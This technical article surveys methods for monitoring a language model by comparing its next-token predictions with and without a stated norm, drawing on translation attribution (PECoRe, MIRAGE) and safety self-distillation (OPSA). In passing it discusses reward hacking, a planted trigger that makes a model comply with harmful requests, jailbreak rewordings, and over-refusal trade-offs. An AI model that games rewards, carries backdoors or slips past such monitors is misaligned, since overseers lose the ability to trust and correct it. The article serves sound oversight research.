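# Comparing a language model's predictions with and without a stated norm to find where its default behaviour departs from it

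## What is compared, and what a difference could mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce a chatbot's reply, whether a recipe or a refusal, software repeatedly picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The probabilities depend on everything in the model's context, which usually holds more than the conversation. Developers also put written instructions there, such as a safety rule or a company's refund policy. A norm is any such rule, principle or policy, and a constitution is a document of many norms, often with priorities among them. Because a norm enters the context as ordinary text, anyone who can read the model's probabilities can run the same model with and without it. The default prediction, p_0, is the model's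 prediction of the next token without the norm, and the norm-conditioned prediction, p_N, is its prediction with the norm.

Where the model's predictions with and without the norm differ, stating the norm changes what the model would write. This does not entail that the model's default breaks the norm. A large difference can appear where the default already complies, and a default that breaks the norm can produce little or no difference. If large differences did reliably mark departures from the norm, an overseer could use them to monitor the model without labelled examples of misconduct, for any rule that can be put into words.

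### One text, two predictions

The two predictions are comparable only if they continue the same text. If the model wrote its own answer in each case, one answer might begin with "Sure" and the other with "Sorry", and a difference at the tenth token would then reflect the previous nine tokens as much as the norm. To avoid this, one can fix the text, feed it to the model twice, with and without the norm in front, and compare the predictions at every position. The part of the text before a given position is called the prefix. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) did this for translation in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. They took a translation that a model had produced with the surrounding context and had the same model predict each token of that translation without the context.

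The comparison needs a text whose tokens both versions of the model predict. Sarti and colleagues used the output of the version with context, but an overseer would want the text that the model writes by default, since that is the behaviour under supervision. On-policy self-distillation, a training method, uses such text. A model without the norm (the student) writes an answer, and a copy with the norm (the teacher) predicts each token of it. Training computes the difference between p_N and p_0 at every token, but only to move the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

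The comparison is limited because the norm-conditioned copy never generates any of the answer. At the fifth token of an answer that begins "Sure, here is how", it can only predict how an answer with that opening continues. This is one reason to expect the differences to be largest near the start of the answer.

### Putting a number on the difference

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes two distributions p and q over the same tokens and averages the gap between their logarithms, with weights from p:

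KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)], summed over all tokens v.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, and it has no upper limit. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The order of the distributions matters because the weights come from the one named first. The forward divergence, KL(p_N‖p_0), uses the norm-conditioned weights, and the reverse, KL(p_0‖p_N), uses the default ones. These labels follow *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which compares a safety-prompted copy of a model with an unprompted one. Other work swaps the labels, so the order of the arguments is the safer guide.

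*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of models that learn to exploit their training rewards, explains what each order of the divergence responds to. Suppose a changed model behaves like the original except that, with a small probability ε, it does something new. When the divergence is weighted by the original's probabilities, it cannot rise much above ε, however unusual the new behaviour is, because the original rarely produces such text. When it is weighted by the changed model's probabilities, it includes the logarithm of how improbable the new behaviour was under the original, which can be large.

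KL(p_N‖p_0) is large when the norm makes likely something the default almost never does, and KL(p_0‖p_N) is large when the norm rules out something the default does. The second is more useful to an overseer looking for misconduct. If the default puts 5% probability on a forbidden token and the norm cuts this to 0.1%, KL(p_0‖p_N) is about 0.15 nats, while KL(p_N‖p_0) is only about 0.05.

Averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence over its two directions gives a symmetric measure. Several studies instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them. It cannot exceed about 0.69 nats, so a single token whose probability the norm reduces to almost zero cannot dominate the result.

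These measures all describe the whole distribution. The log-ratio, log p_N minus log p_0, describes only the token that was written, and it is negative when the norm makes that token less likely. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026), which studies tokens that stay mismatched through training, uses the same quantity with the sign reversed. The log-ratio's average over tokens drawn from the default is minus KL(p_0‖p_N).

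### A worked example

A user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. The norm forbids helping people enter property that isn't theirs. For simplicity, we assume the model's reply can begin with only one of three tokens.

| Opening token | Default p_0 | With the norm p_N | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| Sorry | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

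KL(p_N‖p_0) is 0.10 × (−1.95) + 0.80 × 1.39 + 0, or about 0.91 nats. The reverse, KL(p_0‖p_N), is about 1.08, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.22. If the model writes "Sure", the log-ratio is −1.95, which means the norm makes that token seven times less likely. If it writes "Sorry", as it will one time in five, it has begun to refuse, and the log-ratio is +1.39 but the divergence is unchanged.

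Every number in the table would be the same if "Sure" were replaced with "Hi" and "Sorry" with "Hello". In this version, the user has only said good morning, and the formal wording of the rule about trespass makes the model more likely to choose the more formal greeting. The change has nothing to do with what the rule requires. The formulas don't take into account the meaning of the tokens or the content of the rule, so distinguishing the two cases requires information that none of these measures use.

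Bayes' rule helps to say what the log-ratio does measure. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use the rule to connect a response's probability under a request with a constraint to its probability under the request alone. For a single token y the same step gives

log p_N(y) − log p_0(y) = log P(norm | prefix, y) − log P(norm | prefix).

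On this reading, the log-ratio measures how strongly the token y is evidence that the norm was in the context. This is strictly true only if the model's two runs are consistent with a single joint distribution, which nothing guarantees. The reading is still a useful reminder that a difference between the runs need not reflect obedience to the norm, since stating a rule can also make the text after it stiffer in tone.

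### Two kinds of conflict and two kinds of error

A norm conflict is a point where the model's default behaviour departs from what a stated norm requires. A value conflict occurs when two norms or values favour different responses. For example, when a patient asks for a prognosis, honesty may call for a blunt answer and kindness for a gentler one. Either kind of conflict can occur without the other. If the context contains only a rule about frankness, the prediction may shift considerably even though the gentler default answer was true and broke no rule. If the context contains both norms, their effects may cancel, so the divergence may be small even in the hardest cases.

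The answer a model gives with the norm stated is not always better. Yoon and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantive answer to one request, and language-model judges rated it 9.33 out of 10. When an instruction to include exactly five numbers was added, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. An overseer would probably not want the second answer, even though the default answer missed the constraint.

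Given a threshold for what counts as high, divergence and behaviour combine in four ways.

| | Default complies with the norm | Default violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| High divergence | False alarm | Correct warning |
| Low divergence | Correct silence | Miss |

False alarms are common because almost any change in the context shifts some prediction. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that deleting a single earlier word from a model's written reasoning sometimes shifted the next-word distribution sharply, and that the deleted word could be far back. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trains a model against a copy of itself that has extra guidance on a problem. It restricts that training to the part of an answer after the first error, because the guided copy may differ from the unguided model even on valid steps.

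The two predictions can differ without changing the output. *ProvenAI* (2026) compares predictions with and without one piece of evidence in the context. In one of its cases, both predictions rank the same token first, yet the KL divergence between them is about 0.092 nats. But if the full-context prediction gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, and removing the evidence changes which token ranks first, the divergence must be at least 2(½ − ε)² nats. This minimum is 0.32 nats when the top token's probability is 90%.

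Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, raise a related worry about mathematics. A large gap between the predictions of a copy that has the answer and a copy that lacks it can mean that the guidance is unreliable at that point, or merely that there are several good ways to continue. Their experiment supports the worry only indirectly, because it tested uncertainty scores and not the gap itself. Those scores separated bad branch points from harmless ones with an AUROC of at most 0.57. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The sample held only eight bad branch points.

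The comparison can also miss violations, because it treats the norm-conditioned copy as the standard and that copy can violate the norm too. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding organisational rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The prompt withheld facts that the agents needed to apply the rules, which makes the remaining violations less surprising, but a model given an overseer's norm will often lack such facts too. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a safety policy, and adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak set still succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 62% without the policy. Neither study measured divergence, but when both copies are about to write the same forbidden sentence, their predictions may agree closely, and a monitor that looks for disagreement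 would then miss the violation.

### What would count as evidence

An overseer could rely on the divergence between the two sets of predictions if it peaked at the words where the default behaviour goes wrong, changed with the content of the norm, reflected what drives the behaviour, and predicted violations. A study can support one of these conditions without establishing the others.

A result from mathematics suggests that differences in a model's predictions can help locate errors. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model writes a solution, and a second version of it, the reviser, scores the same tokens after seeing the whole attempt and whether the answer was right. Over 200 responses, most of the difference between the two versions' scores in incorrect responses fell on a small fraction of the tokens, while in correct responses it was spread much more evenly. In one example, the reviser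 lowered the probability of a faulty argument from symmetry and raised that of a sound argument from coordinates. A norm gives the model much less help, because it describes what is forbidden in general and includes no verdict on the text at hand.

Whether divergence depends on what the norm says needs a separate test. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted, shuffled and swapped the rules that compliance detectors are supposed to apply, and accuracy hardly changed. One detector that receives the rule as input changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when a permissive rule replaced the violated one. Deleting the norm always reduces divergence to zero, because the two predictions become identical. But divergence could still respond to the presence of a norm and ignore its content, so the informative test is to swap the norm for a different one.

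In the closest thing to a swap test on the log-ratio, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, placed editorial principles of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation before 1,000 reasoning problems. They measured how much each principle raised the probability of the reference solution, and compared the results with those for principles generated to oppose the real ones. If content mattered in the expected way, the real principles should have helped more. But the opposed principles helped more, more often than not. Ranking principles by the gain gave an AUROC of 0.27 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for a 4-billion one, even after the researchers rewrote the opposed set to sharpen the contrast. The models were very small, and an editorial standard forbids little that would appear in a reference solution, so the result may not carry over to violations. It does show that a principle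 can raise the probability of a text for reasons other than the principle's meaning.

A control for the effect of irrelevant text would help. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) measures the divergence caused by changing one ordinary word in a framing sentence, such as "school's" to "hospital's". It uses the results from 32 such pairs as a baseline for the change being studied. An overseer could similarly compare the norm's effect with that of a neutral passage of the same length.

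An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and warns that conflating them is dangerous. A display that highlights "Sure" in red, in an answer about picking locks, is very plausible, but it is harder to tell whether the signal reflects what drives the behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results may differ between tasks and models.

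An advantage of the divergence is that it measures how much a real intervention, adding the norm, changed the prediction. However, the default model ran without the norm, so the norm's text played no part in producing its answer. A large difference shows that adding the norm would have changed the answer, but the answer's actual cause may be quite different.

That leaves prediction, for which direct evidence is missing. No published study appears to have scored a model's default text by its divergence from a norm-conditioned copy and reported how well the score identifies violations. The closest is PolicyAlign, in which Wu and colleagues had the default copy and a policy-prompted copy each answer a set of synthetic requests. They ranked the requests by the gap between the probability the default copy gave its own answer and the probability it gave the other copy's answer. The Qwen model withstood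 88% of WildJailbreak attacks after training on the top-ranked requests, compared with 74% after training on a random selection, so the gap does help show where a policy matters. However, a language model had written every candidate request to violate the policy, so the experiment didn't test whether the gap can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

In an older method, described in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) scored a whole response for harmlessness by the log-ratio of its probabilities under two opposed prompts, one demanding strict ethics and the other waiving them. They report that on two Llama 2 models this score picked the better of two responses more accurately than the model did when asked to judge. Choosing between two answers under opposite instructions is easier than flagging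 a single answer against one norm.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) compared a model's first-token predictions across sets of prompts to look for a planted trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Predictions for harmless requests diverged much less from those for harmful requests with the trigger than from those for harmful requests without it. The larger divergence arose because the model usually began its refusals with "Sorry" but often began its answers to harmless and triggered requests with "Sure". The comparison was between prompts and involved no norm, but a monitor that flagged large divergences would have flagged the refusals instead of the harmful answers.

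## Translation: finding the words that depend on context and tracing them to their cause

Unlike research on norms, translation research has texts in which people have marked the words that ought to depend on the context. For example, French has two words for "they", the masculine *ils* and the feminine *elles*, and a translator often has to look back a sentence or two to choose between them. If a model's predictions with and without those earlier sentences diverge most at such pronouns, then measuring the divergence can locate the effect of a piece of context to within a word. Sarti and colleagues tested this with PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance), a procedure that first finds the words in an output that depend on the context and then traces each of them back to particular words in the context. Earlier work had mostly studied these problems separately.

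### Finding the words

A model translates "Are they at the hotel?" as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?" when it is given the preceding sentences, and as "Ils sont à l'hôtel ?" when it isn't. If the model then predicts the first translation again without that context, it favours "ils" instead of "elles" after "Sont-", so the divergence between its predictions with and without context is high at that point.

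In the main tests, Sarti and colleagues then marked every token whose score was more than one standard deviation above the mean for its sentence. This rule compares scores only within one text, so it can mark a token even when its score is tiny. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, 19 with a divergence of 0.001 nats and one with 0.01. The threshold is about 0.003, so the rule marks the token with 0.01 even though the context hardly affected it. An overseer who used the same rule would get warnings in almost every answer, including those that comply.

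Sarti and colleagues compared four measures. Two use only the probability of the token that the model wrote. One of these is the log-ratio of that probability with and without context, and the other is the probability with context divided by the sum of the two. The third measure is the KL divergence, weighted by the prediction with context. The fourth uses an attribution method to score how much each input token influenced a prediction, then takes the share of the total that falls on the context rather than on the sentence being translated.

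The test set had 250 film and television subtitles from SCAT+, all with pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence, and 400 handmade examples from DiscEval-MT. Some of the handmade examples also test pronouns, while others contain an ambiguous word such as "bow", which is *arc* in French if it shoots arrows and *ruban* if it goes on a present. All three translation models had been given extra training to use up to four preceding sentences. Sarti and colleagues scored each measure by F1, which combines the share of tokens marked by the measure that humans had also labelled with the share of human-labelled tokens that the measure marked. They plot these scores without a table, so the ranking of the measures is clearer than how well each one performed.

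The KL divergence did as well as the single-token measures or better. The share of attribution falling on the context did poorly, perhaps because a model can draw heavily on the context for a word it would have written without it. The single-token measures did best on sentences where the model produced the right word only when it had the context. The researchers had selected these sentences because the context changed the word, which is what these measures detect, so the selection partly explains the high scores. Scores were lower on the full test sets, especially for ambiguous words.

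Some of the apparent false alarms were real effects of the context. In one subtitle, a speaker tells the story of a doctor's patient in formal French, and the measures marked *votre*, the formal "your", in the next line. The earlier lines had set the level of formality, but the mark counted as a mistake because the annotators had labelled only gendered pronouns. Sarti and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound. For an overseer, this sensitivity to formality is a drawback, because a norm can also change the tone of an answer, and the measures would mark the words affected by that change too.

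When the context supplies facts, the marked words tend to be informative. *Visual-OPSD* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, measures the divergence that extra visual context causes on a fixed text. In its sample answers, the divergence is high on words such as "left", "statue" and "2019" and near zero on function words. The paper's explanation is that the visual context affects the answer but has little effect on its phrasing. Norms often govern phrasing, or whether to answer at all, so their effects may fall on different kinds of words.

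### Tracing a word to its source

Once PECoRe has marked a word, it looks for the part of the context responsible, using a method adapted from Yin and Neubig's *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). Their example is the sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually attribute this prediction mostly to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore ask why the model predicted one word, the target, instead of a named alternative, the foil. Their method attributes the prediction to "dog" when the foil is "crying", and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

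The calculation uses gradients. A model represents each input token i as a list of numbers, x_i, and the gradient measures how fast an output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Let q(y | x) be the model's output for token y given the whole input x. For a target y_t and a foil y_f, the contrastive gradient and the resulting score are

g*(x_i) = ∇_{x_i} [q(y_t | x) − q(y_f | x)]

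S*(x_i) = ‖g*(x_i)‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g*(x_i).

A token scores high if small changes to it would greatly widen or narrow the gap between target and foil. The effect of a token that supports both words equally, as "from" does here, largely cancels out. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the token favours the target or the foil. A variant that multiplies the gradient by x_i gives a signed score that does.

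Yin and Neubig tested the signed variant on people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary attribution and 65.6% with contrastive attribution. When GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability, contrastive explanations raised their accuracy only from 48.3% to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even with contrastive explanations, an overseer would often misjudge what the model was going to do.

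Yin and Neubig's method needs someone to supply the foil. PECoRe uses the token that the model would write next, after the same prefix, if it had no context. In the hotel example, the target is "elles" and the foil is "ils", and the scores show which context words favour one over the other. PECoRe can also take the gradient of the KL divergence, which needs no foil and covers the whole shift in the prediction. Other attribution methods, such as relevance propagation, could replace the gradient.

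Sarti and colleagues first tested the tracing step on words that people had marked as dependent on context, and then on words identified by KL divergence. The second test is more realistic, and its results were worse, especially on the two pronoun sets. Errors in the first step carry over into the tracing step because it ranks the context words for any token it is given, whether or not that token depended on them. Performance also varied widely between examples. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context* (2023), the first version of the paper, concludes that the tracing methods beat chance in most cases.

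Tracing was easier when the context included only the preceding English sentences than when it also included their French translations. If the longer context explains the difference, tracing a word to one clause of a long constitution will be harder than tracing it to a standalone rule.

### When the context causes the error

Sarti and colleagues also ran both steps on Wikipedia text without human labels, raising the threshold to two standard deviations. In the first sentence of a passage about reindeer husbandry among the Sámi, the model mistranslated "reindeer" as *renards* (foxes). The next sentence also mentions reindeer husbandry. The model correctly wrote *rennes* when it translated that sentence alone, but it wrote *renards* again when the context included the first sentence and its translation. PECoRe marked *renards* in the second sentence and traced it to *renards* in the first.

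In a report about Haiti, the context improved the translation instead. The preceding sentence makes clear that "CEP" stands for the country's Provisional Electoral Council. Without that sentence, the model translated "CEP" as a European council, but with it the model wrote *Conseil électoral provisoire*. PECoRe marked *électoral* and traced it to the same word in the context. PECoRe treated the two cases alike, and only someone who knows French can tell that the context harmed the first translation and improved the second. An overseer would face the same problem with a norm that was badly worded or that the model misread.

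Another example shows how the shared prefix hides the later effects of a change. The context led a model to translate "goods" as the masculine *biens* instead of the feminine *marchandises*, so the French for "taxed" later in the sentence also had to be masculine. PECoRe marked *biens* but not the word for "taxed", which does not depend directly on the context. Once *biens* is in the prefix, the predictions with and without the context can both follow from it. Similarly, an answer that goes wrong at one word and stays wrong for a paragraph could produce a single peak.

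### From context to cited documents

Many chatbots retrieve documents and place them in the model's context before answering a question. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) used PECoRe's two steps to find which documents an answer drew on. Their method, MIRAGE, marks the answer tokens that have high KL divergence, traces each to tokens in the documents, and cites the documents containing those tokens.

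The researchers compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgements of whether a document supported an answer, for questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. With a threshold of one standard deviation above each answer's mean, and the top 5% of attribution scores counted as sources, the citations matched the human judgements 83.4% of the time. Tuning the threshold on 142 labelled examples raised agreement to 86.7%. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether one text supports another reached 84.2% when a translation service first put everything into English, and 68.0% on the original languages.

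These figures are encouraging because nobody trained MIRAGE to detect support. A tuned threshold also helps an overseer because it applies to all answers alike and can leave a compliant one unmarked. But tuning requires labels, and comparing predictions was attractive partly because it avoided them. The human judges assessed whether a document supported the whole answer, so a high score doesn't show that MIRAGE marked the right words.

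On longer answers to questions from an internet forum, Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with asking the model to write its own citations. F1 rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for the model Zephyr, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2, where MIRAGE found more of the right citations but also added more wrong ones. These scores measure agreement with the 11-billion-parameter model, which can mistake overlapping words for support. In one answer, Zephyr wrote that entering a code *prevents* false alarms, while a retrieved document explained that the code *stops* an alarm once it has gone off. Zephyr's own citation and the judging model both pointed to that document, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues consider MIRAGE correct, since the document doesn't support the claim. But measuring a document's influence can't establish whether it supports a claim, because a model can rely on a document and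 still misinterpret it.

Later uses have mostly involved questions and documents. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026), a master's thesis that Sarti co-supervised, has a model answer a question, criticise its answer and then decide on a final answer. In one version, gradient-based attribution selects the sentences in the source passages that influenced the output, and the model works from those alone.

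*From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2026), a summary of Sarti's doctoral work, reports an experiment in which 42 professional translators corrected machine translations, some of which had suspect words highlighted. Highlighting reduced critical errors by 15–20%. However, broad measures of quality and productivity did not differ meaningfully between highlights from a trained error detector, from the model's own uncertainty and from human annotators. The experiment did not test highlights from PECoRe, but it suggests caution in judging a monitor by whether its users catch more mistakes, because they may do so simply because highlights make them read more carefully.

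### A norm in place of the context

The procedure can be applied to norms by treating the norm as the context. Sarti and colleagues come close to this in an appendix, where they give Zephyr a fictional shop's refund policy and a customer asks about returning an unworn item bought two months ago. Without the policy, Zephyr answers that most stores offer a full refund within a certain time, usually around 60 days. With it, Zephyr replies that the purchase unfortunately falls outside the policy's 30-day limit. PECoRe marks "unfortunately" and "30" and traces both to the policy's passage allowing returns within 30 days. This is one example without labels to score it against, but it shows that the procedure can connect a refusal to the clause behind it.

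However, PECoRe scored the answer written with the policy, whereas an overseer would score the default answer, in which "60" is the word that contradicts the policy. Ideally the divergence would peak at "60", but it might peak higher at the first word, because the policy-conditioned copy would have begun differently. Sarti and colleagues didn't test this. The KL divergence should also change from PECoRe's KL(p_N‖p_0) to KL(p_0‖p_N), which responds more strongly to words that the norm rules out.

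The tracing step can also run on default text. The target becomes the token that the norm-conditioned copy prefers at that point, the foil becomes the token the default wrote, and the gradient shows which words of the norm favour "30" over "60". With a constitution of many norms, this could indicate which of them is involved. But the norm-conditioned copy is then reading an answer it would probably not have written. Qi and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples in which their model reproduced the recorded answer unprompted. They warn that forcing a model to process an answer it would not naturally generate would probably make the attributions less valid. An overseer can't apply the same filter, because the answers most worth checking are those that the norm-conditioned copy would not give.

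The translation results also show what happens when the context isn't needed. These are the figures for the larger of the two English–French models that Sarti and colleagues tested:

| Test set | Right word with context | Right word only with context |
|---|---|---|
| SCAT+, pronouns | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, ambiguous words | 38% | 10% |

For ambiguous words, then, the model was right in 38 of every hundred cases, and in 28 of those it was also right without the context. In such cases both predictions can favour the same word and the divergence can be small, as it would be if a model's default already complied with a norm. An overseer who concludes that the default complies in these cases is correct, but this may not mean much. Sarti and colleagues note that the words the model got right without context matched its biases, such as using the masculine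 for any pronoun. A model that always writes *ils* is right whenever the group happens to be masculine. Similarly, a model that refuses every question about locks complies with a rule against helping burglars, and the comparison would show no problem until someone locked out of their own house asked for help.

The table also implies that the model failed to produce the right word in 62% of the ambiguous-word examples, even with the context. Where it produced the same wrong word with and without the context, the divergence may have been small. The divergence may also be small when a model violates a norm whether or not the norm is in its context.

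## A safety-prompted copy of the model: where the differences fall

Unlike PECoRe, the training method OPSA scores the text that a model writes by default. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, designed it to make small reasoning models refuse harmful requests without becoming worse at mathematics and programming, a loss known as the safety tax. At each token of the model's default answer, OPSA computes the divergence between the model's predictions and those of a copy given a safety prompt. The researchers also reported where the divergence was largest.

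### Training a model to match its prompted copy

Safety training usually gives a model examples of good answers and makes it more likely to write each token in them. The model learns from text it might never have written itself. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by training on the model's own current output.

In each round of OPSA, the student answers a request without a safety prompt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the same request with a safety prompt in front and predicts each token of the student's answer. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's, and the next round uses new answers from the adjusted student. For a request q, a safety prompt c and a student's answer y, the quantity to reduce is

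Σ_t KL(p_T(· | c, q, y_<t) ‖ p_S(· | q, y_<t)),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's predictions and y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. Before training begins the two copies have identical weights, so p_T is the norm-conditioned prediction and p_S is the default one.

The main experiments average this divergence with its reverse. On the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B, the forward direction alone left fewer harmful answers (11.8% against 15.4%) but more refusals of harmless requests (10.3% against 6.4%). PolicyAlign follows the same procedure with a written policy as the prompt, but uses only the reverse, KL(p_0‖p_N). Wu and colleagues reason that training should stop the student from assigning probability to answers that break the policy, and need not teach it every answer the teacher might give.

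For harmful requests, Fu and colleagues chose a prompt that begins "This prompt contains a harmful request. Your only allowed action is to refuse." For harmless requests, the copy gets a prompt that calls the request safe and forbids refusing. A label on each request determines which prompt the copy sees. An overseer rarely has such labels, and a norm such as "refuse harmful requests" leaves the model to judge whether it applies, whereas OPSA's prompts already state whether the request is harmful. If the first prompt were placed before a question about baking bread, the copy would probably predict a refusal there too, and the divergence would be large even though the norm doesn't apply. The measurements below therefore show where the differences fall when the norm applies and the copy has been told so, but not how often a monitor would raise false alarms.

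### The peak at the start of the answer

Fu and colleagues had the unprompted Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful requests, half plain and half reworded to get past a model's safeguards. They computed the symmetric KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the safety prompt at each token position, and averaged it over the answers. The average peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30.

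The shared prefix probably explains much of this decay, since the prompted copy has to continue whatever opening the default model wrote. The average over the 500 answers probably also mixes harmful answers with refusals, since the unprompted model gave a harmful answer 66% of the time on three standard sets of harmful requests. Separate curves for the two would be more useful to an overseer, because they would show whether the peak distinguishes harmful answers from refusals.

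Some tokens had much higher divergence than others. They included "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", as well as "Title" and the double asterisk that starts bold text. But a word like "Sure" usually comes first in an answer, where divergence is high anyway. To separate the two effects, Fu and colleagues calculated what each token would have scored if only its position mattered:

baseline(v) = average of m(t) over the positions t where token v appears

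residual(v) = average divergence where v appears − baseline(v).

Here m(t) is the mean divergence at position t across all answers. If m(1) is 3 nats and "Sure" appears only at position 1, with an average divergence of 5 nats, its baseline is 3 and its residual is 2. The ten tokens with the highest average divergence had residuals larger than their baselines, so position explained less than half of their scores.

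This is reasonable evidence that the differences depend on more than position, although the selection exaggerates it, because tokens picked for their high divergence will tend to have high residuals. The model computes both predictions before it picks a token, so at the first position they depend only on the request. A high residual for "Sure" there means that the safety prompt changes the prediction most for the kinds of request that the model answers with "Sure". An overseer would want this, since a prompt that tells the model to refuse should change little when the model was going to refuse anyway. For any one of these requests, though, the divergence would be just as high if the model happened to write "Sorry", as in the example of the neighbour's door.

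The formatting marks may differ simply because the safety prompt asks for a brief refusal, and brief refusals have no titles or bold headings. In EOPSA, Liu and colleagues sort tokens into semantic classes to separate the safety signal from stylistic noise that also has high divergence.

### Early tokens in other comparisons

Researchers had already found a similar pattern by comparing models before and after alignment training, which turns a text predictor (the base model) into a helpful and cautious assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked how the base model ranked each token. Over 1,000 examples, the base model's first choice matched the chat version's token at 77.7% of positions. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and many of those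 were stylistic words such as "However" or words of apology and refusal. The KL divergence between the paired models' predictions fell as the answers went on.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. They suggest that people who write training examples rarely write a refusal that follows a harmful opening, so the model gets little training in switching from one to the other. The opening has a large effect even without safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I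 cannot".

A peak in divergence at "Sure" can mark the point where the model commits to answering, but low divergence over the instructions that follow doesn't show that they are safe. These experiments also cover only one kind of norm, which governs whether to answer at all. A rule against revealing a customer's address might only become relevant 200 tokens into an otherwise proper reply, and an early peak isn't evidence about that case.

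Some evidence suggests that early predictions indicate the outcome. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) separated successful from failed attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with an AUROC of 0.77. They used only how strongly the model favoured compliance words over refusal words in its first five predictions, a measure based on fixed word lists rather than a written norm.

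Mathematics makes it easier to test whether a few divergent tokens drive behaviour, because answers are right or wrong. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Divergence was highest at the start of an answer and rose slightly near the end. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers erased them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that such disagreements occur where the base model is uncertain, and that the trained model's choice is nearly always among the base model's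 top five. These results support the idea that large differences can mark important decisions, but they concern accuracy after training, not compliance with a norm.

The early peak in safety comparisons also depends on how developers train the model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training changes early tokens most because they influence every later prediction. Other methods now affect later tokens too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how strongly this suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for reasoning about the intent behind a request. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout its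 answers on safety data and very low on general data.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation before deciding whether to help. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. All three studies compare models with different weights, so they don't show how a prompt would change one model's predictions. But they suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume the differences will be mainly in the opening.

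### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, and their first words may not indicate whether they will refuse a request. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two such models began the vast majority of their responses to harmful requests with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. But forcing responses to start with a single safety-related word cut harmful answers from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in the other.

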